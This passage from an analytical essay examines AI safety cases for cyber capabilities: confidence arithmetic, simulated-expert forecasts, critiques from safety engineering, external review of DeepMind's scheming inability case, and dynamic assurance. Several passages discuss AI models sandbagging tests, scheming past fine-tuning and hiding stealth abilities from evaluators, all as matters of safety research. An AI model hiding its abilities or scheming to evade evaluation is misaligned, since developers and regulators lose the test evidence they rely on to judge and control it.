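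Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven inputs are equal, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give p of about 0.993, so the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult to reach for any component, and that even 95% may easily be too low for a high-risk system. Two of the claims are forecasts of how a company would behave in an emergency, and it's hard to see what evidence could make anyone 99.3% sure of those.

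### Eleven claims at 95%

The same calculation applies to the chain of eleven claims in the table. If a developer is 95% confident in each claim, the product is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. To reach 90% overall, the developer would need about 99% confidence in each claim (0.9^(1/11) ≈ 0.9905).

This calculation simplifies in several ways:

- It covers one risk model and one evaluation set-up. A real case would have more of both.
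- It gives every claim the same confidence. C7.1 only reports a test result, so Barrett and colleagues would set its confidence to 1. C8.1 probably deserves less than 95%.
- It assumes that the claims are independent. If they all stood or fell together, the overall confidence would be 95%. If no two of them could fail at once, it would be 45%.
- It treats every claim as strictly necessary. In fact, a developer whose testers missed a little of the system's ability may still be right, because the threshold may be low enough to allow for it.

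Because of the last simplification, 57% is the confidence that the whole argument holds. C1.1 is probably more likely to be true than that, since it could be true even if the argument for it fails. For example, a developer who tests a tiny model with no knowledge of hacking might argue badly for a conclusion that nobody doubts.

The calculation also penalises thorough developers. Three of the eleven claims (C2.2, C2.x and C3.x) appear only once, four appear once for each risk model, and four appear once for each evaluation set-up. A developer who examined three risk models with two set-ups each would need 3 + 12 + 24 = 39 claims. With 95% confidence in each claim, the product is about 14%. This developer has much better evidence than one who ran a single test, but about a quarter of the confidence.

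### A panel of simulated experts

The calculations need probabilities for the individual claims and defeaters. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had neither human experts nor the time to engage them, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, assigned to 40 different roles such as technology futurist or economist. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

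Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The questions dated from after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended that October. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the Metaculus users, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The comparison somewhat favoured the users, because their last forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news.

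Calibration is a weak test for this purpose, though. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell a likely event from an unlikely one. The panel also avoided extreme probabilities, and Barrett and colleagues attribute its better calibration to this. To distinguish 95% confidence in a claim from 99.3%, a developer needs a method that is accurate at the extremes.

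The table gives the panel's estimates for the template's eight defeaters. The last column covers how much each would damage the example case, in which a data analyst attacks a power company.

| Defeater | Panel's estimate | Damage if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| D8.2: attackers have better training data than the testers | 73% | Little, because the analyst has no such data |
| D2.1: harm from novel attacks outpaces monitoring | 71% | Severe for C2.2 |
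| D3.1: governments keep some attack methods secret | 69% | Probably little, because most secret methods belong to states |
| D5.2: total scores hide particular abilities | 68% | Severe if the analyst needs the hidden ability |
| D2.2: developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% | Considerable for C2.2 |
| D5.1: evaluators choose tasks that suit them | 66% | Severe unless outsiders check the choice |
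| D8.1: some people keep their improvements secret | 62% | Depends on the margin below the threshold |
| D8.3: the system schemes and gets past fine-tuning | 19% | Severe, because no test score would be reliable |

The standard deviation of each estimate over ten runs was only 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but it is evidence of consistency, not accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

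A likely defeater can also be harmless, as D3.1 probably is in this example. If the eight estimates were independent probabilities that the argument fails, it would have about a 0.03% chance of surviving all eight, which is implausibly low for a system that is obviously bad at hacking. Barrett and colleagues expect a real developer to answer most of the defeaters with further work.

The lowest estimate may deserve the most attention. A system that could hide its ability even after fine-tuning would undermine the tests for every risk model. A 19% chance of this is far more than the 1% doubt per claim that 90% overall confidence allows. The figure is also out of date, because GPT-4o-mini's training data ended long before Apollo Research and OpenAI observed sandbagging in controlled tests.

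### Why many practitioners distrust the numbers

Safety engineers were sceptical of such calculations before anyone applied them to AI. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases for real systems. They mostly relied on peer review, checklists and searching for defeaters. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that a single number could capture the qualitative information in a piece of evidence. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which let experts specify how the probability of one claim depends on others. Diemert and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not be typical of the field.

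They also describe an earlier study by Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce the worked examples in papers proposing such methods. Graydon and Holloway mostly failed, or found that the methods gave implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby expected their method to avoid these problems because assessors use it only on arguments that are already sound. But in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they intended numerical assessment mainly for less critical systems. They also held that the absolute values mean little and that assessors should use them only for comparisons, such as between two versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues reached the same conclusion after their own trial.

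In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby went further and stopped recommending either formula for general use. The formulas always give very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignore the shape of the argument. The replacement method considers why a claim has several parts. Some parts cover different circumstances, while others check the same thing in different ways, so each added check may raise confidence. In the template, an automated test and a human uplift experiment partly check the same thing. If a dangerous system had a 30% chance of getting past the first and a 20% chance of getting past the second, and the two were independent, it would have a 6% chance of getting past both. Under the product method, adding the second test would instead lower the developer's confidence.

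Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for numbers. They note that American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. The 57% from the eleven-claim calculation could similarly mislead an executive who saw it without the list of simplifications. Barrett and colleagues advise showing executives the quality of the evidence and argument, and the degree of scientific agreement, alongside any number.

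Confidence estimates are safer to use for comparing steps. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in ten of the eleven claims but only 70% confident in C8.1, the claim about the testers' effort. Multiplying the eleven figures gives about 42%. Raising confidence in C8.1 to 95% would bring the product to 57%, whereas making any other claim certain would bring it only to 44%. The percentages mean little, but the comparison shows that improving elicitation should come first.

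### Which doubts to tackle first

A developer can't investigate every defeater at once, so Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first. Next come those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can make earlier work useless. For the rest, the developer calculates a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

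Probability is the chance that the defeater holds, and impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted it. The developer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

In the example, the seven-day rule has two defeaters, undetected attacks and executives who ignore the shutdown protocol. With every weight set to 1, the detection problem scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the shutdown problem scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should start with detection.

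The result is sensible, but the formula is flawed because it adds probability to impact. A defeater that is 70% likely and has no impact therefore scores the same as one that is 20% likely and has an impact of 0.5, if they take equal effort. Multiplying probability by impact would be better, since a harmless defeater would then score zero. Impact should also measure the damage if the defeater holds, because that is the event whose probability the developer has estimated. Barrett and colleagues warn that the weights strongly affect the result, and that the method doesn't yet deal with defeaters that depend on each other.

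They also advise starting near the top of the argument, where a change may make doubts lower down irrelevant. For this template, that would mean starting with the monitoring of novel attacks. A developer would probably save time by starting at the bottom instead, with elicitation. Running 40 tasks ten times each with a limit of 50 million tokens would cost about $4,000, at the average of $10 per attempt that the AI Security Institute and Irregular reported. If the system exceeded the threshold, the inability argument would fail, and the developer could stop work on the monitoring plan for it.

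### How much a low score proves

The case for starting with elicitation also depends on what a low score proves. Assurance 2.0 assesses evidence with confirmation measures, one of which is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

In the template, the evidence E is a low test score, and the claim C is that the system lacks the ability. The measure is large if E is much more likely when C is true than when it is false. In an invented example, 95% of incapable systems score low, while 30% of capable systems do with poor elicitation and only 5% do with good elicitation. The table shows how confident a developer should be after seeing a low score.

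| Confidence in inability before the test | After a low score, poor elicitation | After a low score, good elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 20% | 44% | 83% |

Elicitation hardly matters for a system that everyone already expects to be weak, but when a system's ability is in real doubt, elicitation largely determines whether the test is worth running.

Testing usually needs support from other information. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use the example of commercial aircraft. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. To show by testing alone that failures occur less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 115,000 years of tests. Regulators can certify aircraft because they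 know much more about them than the test results. An AI developer's equivalent might be evidence that larger models of the same family have also failed the tasks after thorough elicitation. The template does not ask for this kind of evidence, except when it suggests tracking how ability grows with model size.

### A ranking of the steps

The following ranking applies to a developer who wants to release a fairly weak model, keeps control of it, and has a test score somewhat below the threshold. The first step is the most likely to make the argument fail.

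1. **C8.1 and C8.x (elicitation).** Every risk model depends on these claims, and later teams have often beaten the original testers by far more than a plausible margin. The only back-up is a low threshold.
2. **C5.2 (the threshold).** It has to match an apprentice's ability and also allow for whatever the testers missed. No published study has measured apprentices on a suitable set of tasks without AI, so a developer would have to start from expert estimates.
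3. **C2.2 (novel attacks).** This claim has the weakest argument, because its evidence concerns the developer's response after release. It ranks below the first two because a system that fails at familiar attacks is unlikely to invent new ones. The template doesn't use this argument, which would itself depend on good elicitation.
4. **C3.x (the attack scenarios).** The developer needs the premise that AI systems help weaker attackers first, and the evidence for it is mixed.
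5. **C6.x (the evaluation set-ups).** The main gap is an amateur working with a ready-made agent, which the developer can test.
6. **C8.2 (sandbagging).** Its failure would ruin every test, but there is little sign so far that weak models underperform on purpose in hacking tests.
7. **C5.1 and C5.x (the tasks).** Isolated tasks are usually easier than whole attacks, so the known errors mostly make a system seem more dangerous than it is.
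8. **C7.1 and C2.x (the test result and the two categories of attack).** A larger suite and a repeat test would remove most of the doubt about the result, and better definitions would settle C2.x.

Some of these positions could change quickly. C5.2 would fall to the middle of the list if a developer tested several dozen apprentices. C8.1 would also fall if outside teams competed to raise the system's score and gained less than the margin, although C8.x would still need regular checks. C8.2 would rise to the top if researchers found a model hiding its ability in an ordinary hacking test. C2.2 would also rise to the top if the developer released the model's weights, because the developer could no longer take the system offline after a novel attack.

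## Objections from safety engineering to the template as a whole

Safety engineers object to the template's overall approach. Feakins and colleagues criticise most of the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched since 2024, including this template. They think these researchers borrow the name and notation of safety engineering but leave out much of the work that gives a safety case its value.

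### Decisions during design and tests at release

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Testing, such as checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, is one step among many. AI researchers instead argue that a system is safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues write that no other safety-critical industry would consider this sufficient.

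These critics want a safety case that starts much earlier in development. A developer could change its training data or methods to limit what a model knows about weapons. Managers could weigh the dangers of a new type of model before anyone builds it, such as reasoning that is harder to follow. For hacking, the equivalent questions would be how much exploit code to include in the training data, whether to train the model on hacking exercises, and which tools to connect to it. The template has no claims about these decisions.

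Feakins and colleagues also question the usual reason for adopting safety cases, which is that other industries use them. Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues both give this reason, but it is a good one only if the AI version keeps the methods those industries rely on. If it doesn't, Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers describe their work as presenting evidence at release. This is a fair objection to relying on the reputation of safety cases elsewhere, but it doesn't show that any inference in the template is wrong, because the argument from test scores to inability would be just as strong or weak under another name.

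### Hazards, residual risk and paper safety

Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are potential sources of harm. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and a risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the template's example, the hazard is the system's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and the hazardous event is a data analyst using that ability to break into a power company. The template's risk models are therefore roughly a list of hazardous events, without the estimates of probability and severity that would make them risks.

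Engineers then try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they reduce the risk by making the event less likely or less harmful. The remainder is the residual risk, which somebody has to accept or pay to reduce further. Under the British regulatory principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a company may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

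ALARP would sometimes require more of a developer than the template does. Suppose a system solves 9 of 40 hacking tasks and the threshold is 12. The developer finds that leaving one collection of exploit code out of the training data would lower the score to 6, at little cost and without making the system worse at ordinary programming. The system has already passed under the template, so the developer has no reason to act, but under ALARP it should leave the code out. Doing so would also widen the margin below the threshold from 3 tasks to 6, which would help with C8.1, the claim that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the system's ability.

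Feakins and colleagues also propose ALARP for systems that might cause an existential catastrophe, where even a tiny probability seems to give an infinite risk. It is hard to see how ALARP helps there, because no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss. Losses from cyberattacks are large but finite, so ALARP suits the template better than it suits the existential risks that worry many AI researchers most.

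Critics from safety engineering call a failed safety case "paper safety", meaning a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what a company already wants to believe. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. In the template, the evidence most at risk of becoming paper safety is the protocol for revising the safety case (E2.2), the protocol for taking the system offline (E2.3), and the audits of the developer's management (part of E8.1). A developer could have all of these documents without ever having rehearsed a shutdown.

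The test score is less open to this objection because a high score would defeat the inability argument. A reviewer could therefore ask, for each piece of evidence, what result would have stopped the release. For a shutdown drill, that result could be a failure, but a shutdown policy that nobody has tried produces no result at all.

### Replies to the engineers

Goemans and colleagues had already conceded much of this by deliberately limiting their proof of concept to the decision to deploy. They wrote that a comprehensive safety case covering a frontier system's whole lifecycle did not seem feasible in 2024, and offered templates as building blocks for one. The AI Security Institute also expected a full case to cover the developer's organisation, for example its safety culture and its staff's knowledge and training.

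This reply works only if others can add the missing parts later. Feakins and colleagues doubt that separate parts can replace a single safety case, because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, training a model to refuse hacking requests can lower its test scores, and training it on competition exercises can raise them, without a matching change in how much it could help an attacker. Someone who wrote the testing part without knowing about these choices could misread the results. The template could address this fairly easily by requiring the developer to attach a record of relevant training decisions to the claims about tasks and elicitation.

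AI developers also have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do, although this doesn't make the tests more reliable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification, with AI systems that developers keep changing by retraining them, fine-tuning them or giving them more tools. People discover some of an AI system's behaviour only after release. An engineer can calculate the load on a wing from its design, but nobody can work out from a list of training data how many hacking tasks a model will solve.

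Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative, but it too is only a sketch. It starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and covers two hazards: a model that only appears to share its developer's aims, and a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer would present the controls it used during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research and doesn't concern any particular system, so the sketch shows how a broader argument could be organised but not whether a developer could fill it in convincingly.

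The two sides may also disagree about when a developer's organisation matters. Feakins and colleagues read *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) as implying that arguments about organisational and training culture are relevant only for systems with low capabilities. They suggest instead that a more capable system needs a safer organisation around it. They have the better argument when a system is dangerous and only safeguards prevent harm, because people have to maintain those safeguards.

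### Whether the objection applies to inability

An inability argument is less vulnerable to this criticism than an argument from safeguards. Engineers prefer eliminating a hazard to controlling it, and a system that cannot help attackers has no hazard to control. Criminals who steal such a system gain nothing useful, even if the developer's carelessness made the theft easy, whereas those who steal a dangerous system leave its monitoring and access controls behind. The safeguards argument therefore depends on the developer's security, staff and culture every day, while the inability argument depends mainly on what the system can do.

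The engineers' criticism still applies to the evidence for inability. A low score is much more convincing if the developer already had good reason to think the system weak. Design decisions can provide that reason, for example if the model is small and saw little exploit code in training. The template leaves this information out, although it could strengthen the argument more than another round of tests.

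The developer's culture also affects the tests. If managers give the testers two weeks for work that needs two months, the score will probably be too low, and the transcripts may not show why. At this point, the template's only evidence about the organisation is a governance audit. A reviewer would learn more by asking the testers privately whether they had enough time and whether anyone discouraged them from trying harder.

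The criticism applies fully to C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, because its evidence consists of promises about the period after release. Those promises are only as credible as the developer's record of keeping them, so evidence about the organisation is essential in this part of the template.

### Developers who judge their own products

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in concluding that its model is safe. Barrett and colleagues draw on a distinction from psychology between accuracy-oriented reasoning, in which people want the right answer, and goal-oriented reasoning, in which they want a particular answer and so are prone to confirmation bias. For example, a developer might stop looking for better prompts once the model's score is comfortably low, but spend weeks checking a test for errors if the score is too high.

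Barrett and colleagues do not expect developers to become impartial. They recommend a division of labour, in which developers make the strongest case for safety and other people try to break it:

1. The company assembles a team with varied backgrounds. For the cyber template, this would mean at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and frontier AI experts.
2. The team regularly attacks its own argument. One technique is the pre-mortem, in which members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask for the most likely reason.
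3. The company appoints internal challengers, who know the subject but did not help write the case.
4. Outsiders such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

The team revises the case after each round of criticism and records any doubts it cannot remove. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers' different mindset, which had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

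They compare the arrangement to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. But a trial has a judge with no stake in the result, whereas the developer's own executives decide whether to release the system. Prosecutors can also demand evidence, while outside reviewers often see only what the developer shares.

A real review shows how much the access matters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a six-person team examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Stephen Barrett led the team, which included Robin Bloomfield, one of the creators of Assurance 2.0. DeepMind argued that a scheming system would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances), and that its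 tests had not found sufficient ability.

The reviewers found problems before they reached the test results. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the AI" meant the model alone or the model with tools and memory. They also challenged the premise about stealth by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The update only needed privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls.

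The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model did not show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The cyber template has the same gap between C7.1, the claim that the system did not exceed the threshold, and the conclusion that it cannot help an attacker. The reviewers also argued that developers of systems capable of severe harm need evidence about their processes and organisation as well as about the product. Feakins and colleagues make a similar argument.

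The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, so severe criticism is to be expected. They spent about four person-months on a single round and had limited contact with DeepMind. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing definitions. A three-month review would be awkward for the cyber template, because an elicitation claim limited to three months would expire just as the reviewers finished, unless the developer kept testing during the review.

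They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's. Reviewers of a case built on the template could list attack scenarios themselves before seeing the developer's list. Comparing the two lists would test C3.x, the claim that the developer's selection is adequate, better than asking reviewers whether they approve of the selection.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

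Outside challengers can correct a safety case, but Ryan Greenblatt worries about what writing one does to researchers. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he argues that it puts them in the position of trying to justify a model's safety. He thinks the effect is worse because a company would very likely continue even if its researchers could not make a good case, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible.

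Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the available evidence for and against danger, including incidents, mistakes, employees' views, and cases where the evidence is too thin to rule out a risk. A report would not need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would review it and any passages the company had removed before publication. Ideally, outsiders would also write the report, with the same access to the company as employees.

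Greenblatt considers the objection that this shifts the burden of proof. If a company doesn't have to show that its system is safe, it can continue whenever nobody has compelling evidence of danger, and the company controls much of the evidence. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but expects they would respond by writing bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would rarely lead to strong action. He is open to including a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

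The objection about the burden of proof is stronger for hacking than for the misalignment risks that mainly concern Greenblatt. When a system reaches an apprentice's score, critics can point to a definite result, and the developer has to change its argument. OpenAI's delays to Astra show that such a result can slow a release. Greenblatt's worry seems justified where the developer has more freedom, such as in choosing scenarios and tasks or deciding when to stop elicitation. A sensible compromise would be to publish the template's argument together with the evidence against it, including every task suite and set-up the developer tried and dropped.

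Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt partly agrees with them. They think a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is criticising the impoverished version common in AI. They may be right about the theory, but a company under commercial pressure could also produce a poor risk report, as Greenblatt acknowledges.

### Keeping the argument up to date

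Several of the template's claims can become false after release. Under E2.2, the developer commits to revising the safety case when circumstances change, but the protocol determines which changes count. Researchers in aviation have proposed a more systematic approach, known as dynamic assurance. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. They derive safety indicators, which are quantities that engineers measure while the system is in use, and connect them to the safety case. Engineers then use the measurements to revise their assessment of the risk.

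*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., December 2024) uses the cyber template as its example. In a simple dynamic version of the template, the developer would choose an indicator for each claim that might go out of date and set a value that triggers a review. Software would check the indicators regularly. When one crossed its trigger, the affected claim and every claim above it would count as unsupported until somebody dealt with the problem.

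| Claim | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| C8.1: the testers tried hard enough | Best score that outside teams reach with similar models | A gain larger than the margin below the threshold | Repeat the tests with the new method |
| C8.x: under-elicitation has no other important source | Price of tokens | A fall to about 40% of the price at release | Repeat the tests with a larger budget |
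| C3.x: the choice of attack scenarios is adequate | Reports of attacks that used AI | A confirmed attack of a kind missing from the list | Add the scenario and test it |
| C6.x: the evaluation set-ups are adequate | Tools and agents that customers connect to the system | A new kind of tool | Test the system with that tool |

The price trigger is based on two earlier figures. A system that solves 9 of 40 tasks is 7.5 percentage points below the threshold of 12, and each doubling of the token budget added roughly 5.4 points in the AI Security Institute's example. At that rate, the margin would disappear after 7.5 / 5.4 ≈ 1.4 doublings, or a budget about 2.6 times as large. An attacker with the same $1,000 could afford that budget once the token price had fallen to 1 / 2.6, or about 38%, of its original level. This is only a rough guide, because the example concerned recent frontier models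 and a weaker system might stop improving much earlier. In that case the trigger would cause an unnecessary test, which is a less serious mistake than missing a necessary one.

DeepMind uses a simpler safeguard against going out of date. If a model stays below an "alert threshold", the company assumes that models it develops before its next regular tests will also stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case objected that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness, because these also make products more useful. The same is true of hacking, since a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at finding flaws in programs. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, which the triggers in the table would do for the cyber template.

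Automatic checks can measure only what somebody thought to include, so they would probably miss a new kind of attack. If the original threshold was wrong, the developer could update everything else on schedule and still reach the wrong conclusion. A trigger also does not address defeater D2.2, that developers have strong reasons not to shut a system down. The system would normally stay on the market while the testers repeated their work, unless the developer had agreed beforehand to restrict it.

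### What developers and the Institute did next

Before the template appeared, AISI noted that two developers had included safety cases in their plans for more capable models. Anthropic's policy included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's included a "safety case with red team validation". DeepMind later made an inability argument like the template's, but about scheming. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used this argument to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

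As of April 2026, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) web page on safety cases listed three posts, the second of which was about the template. In the latest, from February 2025, AISI described safety cases as a way to check a particular system against a company's general safety framework. It also conceded that nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases were not yet possible.

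In 2025 the Institute's researchers also helped write safety case sketches for systems that might be capable of serious harm. These were based on controlling an untrusted model, on using debate between AI systems to train an honest one, and on safeguards against misuse. The engineers' questions about design, staff and organisation matter considerably more for those arguments than for the argument that a system is bad at hacking.
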